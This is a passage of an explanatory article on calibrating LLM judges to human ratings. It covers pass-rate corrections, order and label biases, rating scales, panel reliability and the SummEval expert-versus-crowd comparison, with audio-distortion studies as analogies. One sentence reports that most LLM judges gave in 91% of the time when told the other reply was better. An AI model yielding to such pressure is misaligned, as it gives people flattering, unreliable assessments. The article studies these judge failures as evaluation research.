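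All six LLM judges gave long answers lower scores than people did, although developers often worry that such judges favour long answers. If two answers have the same judge score, Bridge therefore predicts a higher human rating for the longer one. Correcting for a supposed preference for length would have moved these judges' scores further from the panel's.

In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) predict the human rating from the judge's written explanation and its original score. A language model turns the explanation into a list of numbers, and a regression combines these with the score. The regression can reproduce the original score by giving the explanation no weight, so with enough data it should do no worse than the judge alone. The published version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), reports consistent improvements over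 the original judges on the measures each regression was trained to improve, and results competitive with a larger model.

Developers who can change a model's internal calculations have another option. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, trained a small add-on that adjusts the judge's internal state before it gives a rating. Across 14 benchmarks, the average rank correlation with human judgements rose from 0.449 to 0.579. Providers of commercial models usually don't give users this access.

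Calibration can also make an uninformative judge look accurate. Lyu and Thompson used isotonic regression to calibrate the judges, which brought the average score of every judge that had scored nearly all the responses to within 0.003 points of the workers' average. But the best calibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, and its typical error was 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for giving every response the average rating. When they calibrated the probability of acceptance directly, the overall pass rate was accurate to within 0.1 percentage points, but a constant calculated from the human ratings did about as well. Developers should always compare a calibrated judge with such a constant, because the accuracy may come entirely from the human ratings.

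### Correcting a pass rate

If a judge only passes or fails each answer, a developer can correct the overall pass rate without converting individual scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses four quantities:

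- θ is the share of answers that people would pass, which the developer wants to know.
- p is the share that the judge passes.
- q₁ is the probability that the judge passes a good answer.
- q₀ is the probability that it fails a bad one.

The judge passes some good answers and, by mistake, some bad ones:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

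Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 62% of a chatbot's answers. On human-rated examples, it passes 90% of good answers and fails 60% of bad ones. The true pass rate is then (0.62 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.5 = 0.44. This can be checked with 100 answers, 44 of them good. The judge passes about 40 of the good answers and about 22 of the 56 bad ones, for a total of 62.

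The denominator measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. Here it is 0.5, so any error in p doubles in the corrected pass rate. Errors in q₀ also shift the corrected rate, which is 0.38 if the judge really fails 55% of bad answers instead of 60%, and 0.49 if it fails 65%. If a judge passes good and bad answers equally often, the denominator is zero and no formula can recover the pass rate from its verdicts.

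Estimating q₀ and q₁ requires human ratings, which might be more useful for measuring the pass rate directly. Suppose the developer in the example has 1,000 judged answers, plus 100 good and 100 bad answers that people have rated. The usual uncertainty formula gives a range of about 0.31 to 0.57 for the true pass rate. If people had instead rated 200 of the chatbot's answers and the developer had not used a judge, the range would have been about 0.37 to 0.51, roughly half as wide.

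Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge does better than people alone on the same number of human ratings. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right more than 85% of the time even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good, and about 93% of the time if 90% are good. They estimated the accuracy of several judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and report on their conference poster that none was accurate enough yet.

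The correction removed most of the bias in a test on six models from the same site, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The 95% ranges contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The correction is more attractive if a developer can measure q₀ and q₁ once and use them for many models. The models can have different pass rates, because q₀ and q₁ don't depend on the pass rate. In the example, 64% of the answers that the judge passes are actually good. If the next chatbot gives good answers 80% of the time, that figure rises to 90%, so a rule that converts each pass into a 64% chance of being good would underrate the chatbot.

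AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from a research group in Singapore, describes using human ratings to correct automated judges. The group had 14 language models assess one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written for school exercises. The judges passed more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Even a majority vote among all 14 misjudged a model's quality by as much as 14.8 percentage points. The group then used human ratings of feedback from five models to fit a regression that estimated each judge's error rates on valid and invalid feedback. This reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. The ratings took about 200 hours, and the group had them for only six models, so the method needs testing on more models.

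### When one correction serves two models

Reusing q₀ and q₁ is only safe if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when it doesn't. He calls the denominator J. If two models share a correction, the estimated gap between them is:

θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J

Suppose models A and B each get half their answers correct. The judge passes 90% of correct answers from either model, but it also passes 40% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. It therefore passes 65% of A's answers and 70% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates, for which J is 0.5, widens this false gap from 5 points to 10.

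Fiedler found a worse case with real models. He compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, so a negative figure means Qwen appears better.

| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw judge scores | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
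| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In biology, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% range for the shared correction was −49 to −19, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong answer. Correcting each model separately avoided this false confidence, but the range of −64 to +53 was too wide to show which model was better.

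PPI++ averages the human ratings of each model's own answers, then adjusts that average according to the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on the rated ones. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate stays close to the human average. In biology, PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. Across two sizes of human-rated sample, three of its four ranges excluded the true value.

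Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the values differ. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost equal. The check can therefore catch some cases where sharing a correction is unsafe but miss others. It also requires human ratings for each model, and sharing was attractive because it reduced the need for them.

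Methods like PPI++ may help little when the judge is weak. Lyu and Thompson's best calibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, so they calculated that a simple adjustment of this kind could reduce the uncertainty by at most 4.3%.

### When the human ratings move

All these methods use human ratings as the target, so if the ratings are unstable, the correction will be too. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, studied 242 customer-service conversations with automated voice agents in retail and telecoms. Three trained annotators and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the conversations on a range of measures. For each measure, the researchers divided the first annotator's average by a judge's average to get the factor that would convert the judge's average into the annotator's.

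For some measures, such as turn efficiency, the same multiplier would work whichever annotator the developer chose. Turn efficiency compares the fewest turns a task needs with the number the agent took. In telecoms, the three annotators' averages for this measure were fairly close, and the first annotator's were between 0.83 and 0.97 times the judges'.

Counts of the turns an agent needed to recover from an error were much less consistent. In one telecoms set-up, the annotators' averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns, while GPT-4.1's was about 0.2. Matching GPT-4.1's average to a human's would take a multiplier of about 6, 22 or 9, depending on the annotator. Singh and colleagues conclude that such measures need clearer instructions for the human raters before anyone corrects the judge. They compared averages and didn't test their multipliers on new conversations, so their results indicate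 where a correction could work but don't prove that it does.

Agreement among annotators also doesn't guarantee that a correction will work in another domain. One safety measure is the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that the agent carried out only after the customer confirmed them. In telecoms, all three annotators gave high averages, between 0.79 and 1.00, while the judges gave about 0.2. With no information about the customer in the agent's prompt, the multiplier for GPT-4.1 was 5.5 in telecoms and 1.4 in retail. Applying the telecoms multiplier to the retail conversations would give a score of about 2.6, but the measure can't exceed 1.

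## When the same output is judged differently in different contexts

Calibration assumes that each output has one rating for the metric to match. If people would rate the same output 4 in one setting and 3 in another, no correction that ignores the setting can match both. An order-weighted score makes a similar assumption about each harmonic, because it gives the ninth harmonic the same weight whatever the listener has just heard.

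### A test for a fixed signal property

A quality is a fixed signal property if the output alone settles it, whoever judges the output, whatever surrounds it and whatever its makers were trying to achieve. Let R(x, c) be the average rating that people give output x in context c, where the context includes who they are. The quality is fixed if, for every output and every pair of contexts:

R(x, c₁) = R(x, c₂)

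To test whether context affects judgement, an experimenter keeps the output identical, changes one thing about the context, and checks whether the average rating moves by more than it would in an unchanged repeat of the experiment. If the rating moves by d, a metric computed only from the output must be wrong by at least d/2 in one of the two contexts, because it gives the same score in both.

If an output's rating changes with the context, the quality being rated isn't fixed, but an unchanged rating shows only that one particular change didn't matter. If a change of context lowers every rating equally, the metric can still rank outputs correctly, although its pass rates will be wrong. If the change affects some outputs more than others, the ranking may be wrong too.

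The test can't distinguish a real change in quality from a rater's mistake. A translated drug label may really be worse for a patient than for a pharmacist, but a rater who scores it lower only because they read it second is making a mistake.

### What Wigan's listeners expected

Wigan first ran tests that included clean pulses for comparison, and concluded that people compare a distorted sound with what they expect to hear. He then left out the clean pulses and played short melodies on a simple electric piano. Rutkowski, who prepared the Polish digest of Wigan's article, describes the results.

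In one experiment, listeners compared two 1.5-second melodies played half a second apart. Wigan gave the opening notes of melody A 6 units of distortion and its last note 8. He gave the opening notes of melody B 3 units and adjusted its last note until listeners found it as unpleasant as A's. They settled on 6 units. B's last note would have needed 8 units if only the last note had mattered, or 5 if only the jump from the opening notes had mattered, so listeners seem to have responded to both. Without its threshold, Wigan's score rises in proportion to the strength of the distortion, so it would rate A's last note a third worse than B's, although listeners found them equally unpleasant.

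Another pair of melodies ended on the same G at the same loudness, but in one the volume rose in steps, with a final rise of 4 decibels on the G. Listeners found the two final notes equally unpleasant only when Wigan cut the distortion after the crescendo to 70% of that in the other melody.

Ratings also drifted down during the test. Thirty-one BBC staff rated five-second excerpts of piano music from 0 (inaudible distortion) to 5 (too bad for a BBC programme). Over 24 excerpts, which took about five minutes, their ratings fell to about 63% of the starting level. An excerpt that would have scored 3 at the start would have scored about 1.9 at the end. Wigan blamed constant exposure to heavy distortion. He drew the trend line by eye, so the size of the drift is approximate.

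Listeners to a news bulletin in Arabic and a story in Spanish could hear distortion but could barely tell a little from a lot. Wigan thought this was because they didn't know the languages and so had no sense of what was normal. This result is less convincing because the recordings changed along with the listeners' knowledge, and clipping might be harder to hear in Arabic speech than in piano music. Playing the same recording to Arabic speakers would have shown which explanation was right.

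These experiments show that people's tolerance for distortion depends on context. Wigan varied the amount of distortion but not the mixture of orders, so the experiments don't show whether the relative weights of different harmonics also depend on context. An engineer could still defend n² as a way to compare two amplifiers playing the same music to equally fresh listeners, but would find it much harder to defend a fixed score above which distortion is unacceptable.

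### Fidelity and preference

The same harmonic distortion can be a merit or a fault depending on how an amplifier is used. A high-fidelity amplifier's output closely matches its input, but listeners may prefer a less faithful sound. Guitarists have often preferred valve amplifiers, which distort more and clip more softly, because the amplifier is part of the instrument. Keith Howard points out in Stereophile that similar distortion in a home amplifier would change the guitar's sound a second time, and would also change every voice and violin.

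In a 1977 *Hi-Fi News* article, Jean Hiraga compared amplifiers and concluded that the most natural sound comes from a pattern in which both even and odd harmonics are present and weaken steadily as the order rises. He held that an amplifier with much less distortion but a different pattern would sound less natural. Howard objected that Hiraga had compared whole amplifiers, which differ in many other ways.

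Howard's own test avoided this problem. He wrote software to add patterns of harmonics to digital recordings, and applied four patterns to seven recordings, including a vocal quartet, a harpsichord and a violin. He compared each result with an undistorted version over headphones and loudspeakers. The table combines his impressions with THD figures that morricab lists.

| Harmonics added | THD | Howard's impression |
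|---|---|---|
| Orders 2 to 9, growing steadily weaker (Hiraga's pattern) | 3.33% | "Dirty", but not unpleasant |
| The same pattern at a tenth of the amplitude | 0.33% | Closest to the undistorted version |
| Only the odd harmonics of Hiraga's pattern | 1.00% | Unpleasant, with a tiring edge |
| Only the even harmonics of Hiraga's pattern | 3.18% | Unnatural, but less bad than the odd ones |

Howard didn't prefer any of the patterns to the undistorted recording. Hiraga's pattern annoyed him less than the odd harmonics alone, although it had more than three times the THD. This gives some support to Hiraga's view of which distortion is least bad, but none to the idea that distortion improves the sound.

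The test was too limited to settle the matter, partly because Howard was the only listener and wasn't blinded. In *Follow-Up*, Howard (2006) adds that the original software didn't keep the music at exactly the same level, which could have affected his impressions. The software also couldn't imitate the magnetic effects of transformers, so it left out part of what many valve amplifiers do.

A larger blind test found a small preference for distortion. In *BLIND TEST RESULTS Part II* (Archimago, 2020), 67 listeners at home ranked four versions of the same music, with THD of 3%, 0.3%, 0.02% and practically zero. Among the 55 who reported hearing a difference, the 0.02% version did better than chance would predict (p < 0.05). But none of the other three versions gave a significant result, and four independent tests would produce at least one by chance about 19% of the time. The 0.02% version was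 also labelled C for every listener and the undistorted one B, and Archimago suspects that C may have benefited from coming straight after B.

### The order of two answers

The order in which LLM judges read two answers has a similar effect on their judgements. The test is easy to apply here because swapping the answers doesn't change either of them.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which a language model chose between a human-written text and a model-written one, in both orders. In the median run, swapping the texts changed the model's choice for 40% of the pairs. One judge chose the first text 92% of the time, and another chose the second 89% of the time. Some of these judges were old models, such as GPT-3.5, but newer ones have the same problem. For *Tampered ML* (2026), researchers asked models to choose between a machine-learning experiment and a version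 with a flaw added. Models often chose correctly in only one order, usually the one with the original first.

Running the judge in both orders makes it possible to separate the effect of order from the effect of content. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) gives the calculation. Let s(A, B) be the judge's score when it reads A first, with a positive score favouring whichever answer came first. Then:

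content = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

Suppose the score is 3 when A comes first and 1 when B does. The content part is 1, so the judge slightly favors A. The order part is 2, which outweighs the content part, so the judge picks whichever answer comes first. The paper examines an evaluator trained on human preferences between chatbot replies. Its order part was on average 1.5 times as large as its content part. Using only the content part, the evaluator picked the human-preferred reply 64.7% of the time.

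Order can affect scores even when a judge rates one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines judges that rate a story or summary on several criteria in one prompt. Changing the order of the criteria significantly changed the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

A judge can also give the same verdict whichever output it sees first and still disagree with people. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 83% of pairs on creative quality and 77% on following instructions. It agreed with human reviewers on 40% of pairs for creative quality and 63% for following instructions. These figures are rough because there were only 30 pairs, each with one reviewer.

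### What else is in the test

People's ratings of an output depend on the other outputs they hear. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with ratings of 187 sources of speech on a five-point scale. They then had new listeners rate recordings from only the best half, the best quarter, the best eighth and the top 11, five of which were human speech. One synthetic voice scored 1.28 points lower among the top 11 than it had among all 187. Many listeners who heard only the top 11 gave some of those recordings the lowest grade, which nobody had done in the original test.

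Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this to listeners' tendency to use the whole scale, whatever they are rating. The use of new listeners may explain some of the drop, but the level of the ratings clearly depended on what else was in the test. The ranking of the top 11 sources also changed a good deal, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.31 between the two tests. Much of that change may be noise, because the original test had found a significant difference in only two pairs of these sources, and both pairs kept their order.

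Developers have trained some automated predictors on the original ratings, so a score of 4 from one of these predictors means roughly "4 in a test alongside many older and worse voices". Listeners comparing only current systems might give the same recording a 3.

The other options in a list can also affect which one an automated system prefers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a strict test, which a judge fails if it prefers A to B when the third option is C but prefers B to A when the third option is D. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, sorted bank customers' questions into categories. Adding an unrelated category changed Jev's top choice for 5–6% of questions, and adding a paraphrase of an existing category changed it for 15%. Among questions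 where the choice was close, a paraphrase changed it for 31%. This is only indirect evidence about judges that rate answers, because the task was different, but it suggests caution when a judge ranks several answers and two are nearly identical.

### The grading scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same twelve graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls if one set is consistently higher.

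Agreement between the students' average and the judges' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Li and colleagues favour the 0–5 scale, but the differences are small, and 0–10 did best on the open-ended questions.

Each judge's consistency with itself is more informative. The researchers converted the three scales to a common range and compared each judge's scores for the same items. Agreement averaged 0.95 for sentence toxicity and 0.96 for moral choices, but only 0.74 for answers to open-ended questions. Toxicity scores therefore nearly pass the test for a fixed signal property, while scores for open-ended answers fail it. Some of the inconsistency is probably random, because the judges ran at a setting that varies their answers even when the scale stays the same.

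Changing the judging format has a similar effect. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), every model tested often gave individual answers scores that were inconsistent with its choices when comparing them in pairs.

### What raters are told

Information about an output can change its rating even when the output stays the same. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested this with passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and GPT-4's versions in 30 of those styles. In the study, 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style, with no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

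| Labels | People choosing the AI text | AI judges choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points. The effect on the AI judges was about as strong with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the bias.

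A different experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no clear effect of author labels on people's ratings. Each participant saw one of two very short stories by Claude, with a human author's name, an AI author's name or no author line. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with neither, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Participants did believe the labels, since they estimated a writing time of 148 minutes for stories with the human label and 6 minutes for stories with the AI label.

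This result doesn't contradict Haverals and Martin's. With 254 participants, the true difference between the human and AI labels could plausibly range from 0.6 points in favour of the human label to 0.2 in favour of the AI label. Participants also saw only one story, and a label may matter more when a text with the opposite label is beside it. An average can also stay the same when individual judgements change. Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while those who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

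Adding a label also adds text, and the extra text alone can affect an automated judge. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), a format that left the source unspecified lowered the probability Jev gave to one of two summaries by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Researchers should therefore compare a label with a neutral label rather than with no label.

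People may not hold firm preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot replies. The software sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They didn't object in 91% of 200 such swaps, and some praised the reply they had rejected. This makes written justifications weak evidence of a settled preference, though it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. Some people may have noticed the swap and not mentioned it, and many of the pairs may have been close in quality. LLM judges were no firmer, with the median judge of 13 giving in 91% of the time when told that the other reply was much better.

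### Raters outside their field

Some people who rate AI outputs are like Wigan's listeners hearing Arabic. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two annotators checked revised chatbot answers on a wide range of subjects. They marked some as "unfamiliar" and reported that they couldn't be sure the revisions hadn't introduced new faults. One annotator specialized in code and mathematics, but the subjects were too varied for any two people to know them all.

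How well a metric appears to perform can depend on the expertise of the human raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people on 1,600 news summaries. The larger judges' quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those from all eight human raters (five crowd workers and three experts) and 0.69 with those from the experts alone. Both comparisons used the same summaries and the same judge scores.

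### Giving the metric the context

A developer could accept these results and reply that context is just another input. Instead of a score M(x) that depends only on the output, the metric could calculate M(x, c). Many metrics already do this to some extent. PEAQ compares a recording with the original, translation metrics read the source text, and HealthBench has a separate rubric for each conversation. In a weighted sum, each weight would depend on the context:

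score = Σ wₖ(c) · eₖ

Here eₖ is the amount of fault k and wₖ(c) is its weight in context c. Context-dependent weights are a good solution when the context is known and really changes the quality. Distortion could have a negative weight for a guitar amplifier and a positive one for a home amplifier, and an unexplained technical term could count heavily in a leaflet for patients but not in a note for doctors.

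Estimating separate weights for each context can take many more ratings, though. With 20 kinds of fault, five kinds of reader and four purposes, there are 400 weights to estimate instead of 20. An LLM judge doesn't need explicit weights, because the developer can describe the reader and purpose in the prompt. But the developer still needs human ratings from each context to check that the judge uses the description as people would. In Haverals and Martin's results, for example, adding correct labels increased the difference between how often people and AI judges chose the AI text from 6 percentage points to 18.

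Order, fatigue and misleading labels are different because they change the rating without changing the quality. A developer should remove their effects from the human ratings and keep them out of the finished metric. Randomising the order and hiding the labels is often enough. Otherwise, the developer can estimate the effect and subtract it, as Wigan did when he measured the influence of pitch as a departure from his fatigue line.

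Extra inputs don't help if nobody recorded the relevant context. A chatbot's developer, for example, may not know what a user has just read or why they want the answer. Extra inputs also don't help if the raters couldn't judge the material. If raters can't distinguish mild from severe distortion in Arabic, the developer needs different raters, because labelling a recording as Arabic won't correct their ratings.

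The hardest case is a preference that depends on how the experimenter asks. If people prefer answer A to answer B side by side but rate B higher when they see each alone, neither result is obviously the true one. The developer has to choose a format, preferably the one closest to how users see the answers. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so ratings of single answers may be a better guide to their satisfaction than side-by-side comparisons.

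## Whose judgement the score is fitted to

An output's context includes the people who rate it, and a metric fitted to their ratings reflects their standards. Wigan's six experienced listeners may have minded high harmonics more, or less, than ordinary radio listeners did. The fourth assumption behind an order-weighted score is that the panel represents the people whose judgement matters. Close agreement within a panel is not evidence that it does, though developers often treat it as such.

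### Reliability and validity

A panel's ratings are reliable if they are consistent across raters or sessions, and valid if they measure the quality the developer wants to know about. Suppose ten people who can't read Hungarian rate the accuracy of translations from Hungarian into English. They will probably all reward fluent English, so their ratings could agree closely and still be a poor guide to accuracy. Likewise, the close agreement among listeners in Tan, Moore and Zacharov's study was evidence only of reliability.

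It helps to divide a rating into four parts:

rating = Q + S + L + E

Q is the quality the developer wants to measure. S is an error that the whole panel shares on that output, such as the credit the ten raters give to a fluent mistranslation. L is one rater's general leniency or severity. E is random variation that would differ if the same person rated the output again. Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of L and E but does not change S.

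Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, analyse a similar model for speech, image and video tests. In their model, the average of many votes approaches the true quality plus the raters' average bias. They assume that this average bias is zero, which they call "the bedrock of all subjective tests". Even if it were not, the ranking would stay the same as long as S was the same for every output, but an S that favours some outputs over others can change it.

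Two raters may disagree by chance or because they consistently apply different standards. One round of ratings can't show which, so the same people have to rate the same outputs twice. A rater who dislikes formal answers will mark them down both times, whereas chance differences won't repeat.

Automated judges can also be consistent without agreeing with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two models score 300 chatbot answers three times each, from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave an identical score all three times for 97% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92%. But their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because the scores of any two raters correlated at 0.97 on average. Both models are small and dated, so the low correlations are weak evidence about current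 models, but even a better judge's consistency wouldn't show that it agreed with people.

### The ceiling on correlation

Chance in the ratings limits how well any metric can correlate with them. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the limit. Let T be the average rating that an unlimited supply of similar raters would give an output, and let Y be the average from the actual panel. Y is T plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to T, so:

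Var(Y) = Var(T) + Var(noise)

A perfect metric would output T. Its covariance with Y is Var(T), which makes its correlation with the panel:

Var(T) / √[Var(T) · Var(Y)] = √[Var(T) / Var(Y)] = √R

R is the panel's reliability, the share of the variance in its average ratings that isn't noise. It is also the expected correlation between the average ratings of two similar panels that rate the same outputs.

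Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, applies this to crowdworkers' ratings of news summaries. For coherence, one crowdworker's ratings correlate with another's at r = 0.493. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this into the reliability of an average over k raters, here five:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r] = (5 × 0.493) / (1 + 4 × 0.493) = 0.83

The ceiling is √0.83, or 0.91. A judge with a correlation of 0.88 against this panel would have almost no room to improve.

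The ceiling helps diagnose a weak result. Cumlin tested a speech-quality predictor whose scores had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' ratings overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling 0.70. Noisy ratings therefore explain part of the drop, but the predictor was also worse on this material. Across 18 tests of speech, images and video, Pieper and Voran found ceilings between 0.86 and 0.99.

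A high ceiling doesn't show that the panel is the right one, because T is the long-run average of raters like these and so includes S, their shared error. Cumlin assumes that a repeat of the test would use a similar group with similar biases. The ten raters who can't read Hungarian could have a reliability of 0.95 and a ceiling of 0.97, and a metric that measured only fluency might come close to that ceiling.

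### Two panels, one judge

For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had two panels rate the same summaries, so the two sets of ratings could be compared directly. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts who had written papers on summarisation rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Five crowdworkers rated each summary on the same scales, with the same instructions.

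The experts' and crowdworkers' ratings could differ a good deal. One summary of an article about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace was factually correct but ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Another summary claimed that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, but the crowdworkers gave it 3.4, more than they gave the correct summary. Over the whole set, Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation near zero between the two panels' average scores.

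Narayanan asked how this affects the apparent quality of an LLM judge. Qwen2.5-32B scored every summary once, and Narayanan compared the same scores with each panel's judgements.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
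| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer who had only the expert ratings would consider this judge fairly good, while one who had only the crowd's ratings would consider it useless. Checking reliability would not reveal a problem with either panel, since the experts' reliability was between 0.71 and 0.96, depending on the quality being rated, and the crowd's was about 0.83 for every quality.

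The judge's weakness doesn't explain its low correlation with the crowd. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, and larger models didn't predict them much better either. Narayanan ran six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with one dip, while the average correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

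### What the ratings distinguish

To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan calculated the share of the variance in its ratings explained by a grouping of the summaries. If one system's summaries consistently score higher than another's, grouping by system will explain a sizeable share. Even random ratings would produce a small share, so the last row of the table shows the share expected by chance.

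| Ratings | Variance explained by the system | Variance explained by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowd | 0.6–1.2% | 11–16% |
| Judge (32B) | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Chance | 0.9% | 6% |

Unlike the crowd's ratings, the experts' ratings separate the 16 systems. The crowd rated summaries of some articles higher than summaries of others, whichever system wrote them. This isn't necessarily a fault, since some articles may be harder to summarise, and the experts' relevance ratings also varied more with the article (23%) than with the system (18%). But however reliable the crowd's ratings are, a developer can't use them to choose a system.

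System and article together explain less than a fifth of the variance in the crowd's ratings, although about 83% of that variance is reproducible. The crowdworkers must have agreed about differences between individual summaries that the experts and the judge didn't pick up. Alternatively, the released data may pair some of the crowd's ratings with the wrong summaries of the same article. This would preserve the agreement within the crowd and the effect of the article, but remove the effect of the system and most of the correlation with the experts. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published figures for agreement within each panel, but such a mix-up wouldn't change those figures. Neither paper reports such an error, but it would be worth ruling out.

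Narayanan doesn't identify the cause and warns against concluding that crowdworkers are poor raters. The panels also followed different procedures. The experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores and reconsider large disagreements. This raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The crowdworkers had only one round and reached 0.49, which was higher than the experts' first-round agreement.

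The study also covers only one dataset, one prompt template and one family of models, which dates from 2024. Evidence from translation supports its finding, since professional translators and crowd workers also ranked systems very differently. Few datasets allow wider tests. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges and found that only *SummEval* supported the whole analysis item by item. The DICES datasets, for example, also have separate panels that rated every item, but all the responses come from a single model, so there are no systems to compare.

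### Items on which people disagree

A judge can also look better than it is because people disagree among themselves. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a third rater who tosses a coin will always match one of them. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped items by how much people agreed before comparing people with judges. The next table gives their results for Claude 3 Sonnet on about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people had marked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

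| Items | Share of items | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge's agreement with the majority (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge appears as good as a person in the top row because of the items people found difficult, where matching the majority answer is easier than matching another individual's answer. On the items where all five people agreed, the judge gave a different answer 11% of the time. Comparing this with the figure of 1.00 for people is slightly unfair to the judge, because the researchers selected these items for unanimity and a sixth person might also have disagreed. Even so, a judge's mistakes are easiest to identify on the clear items, and a single overall figure doesn't show them.

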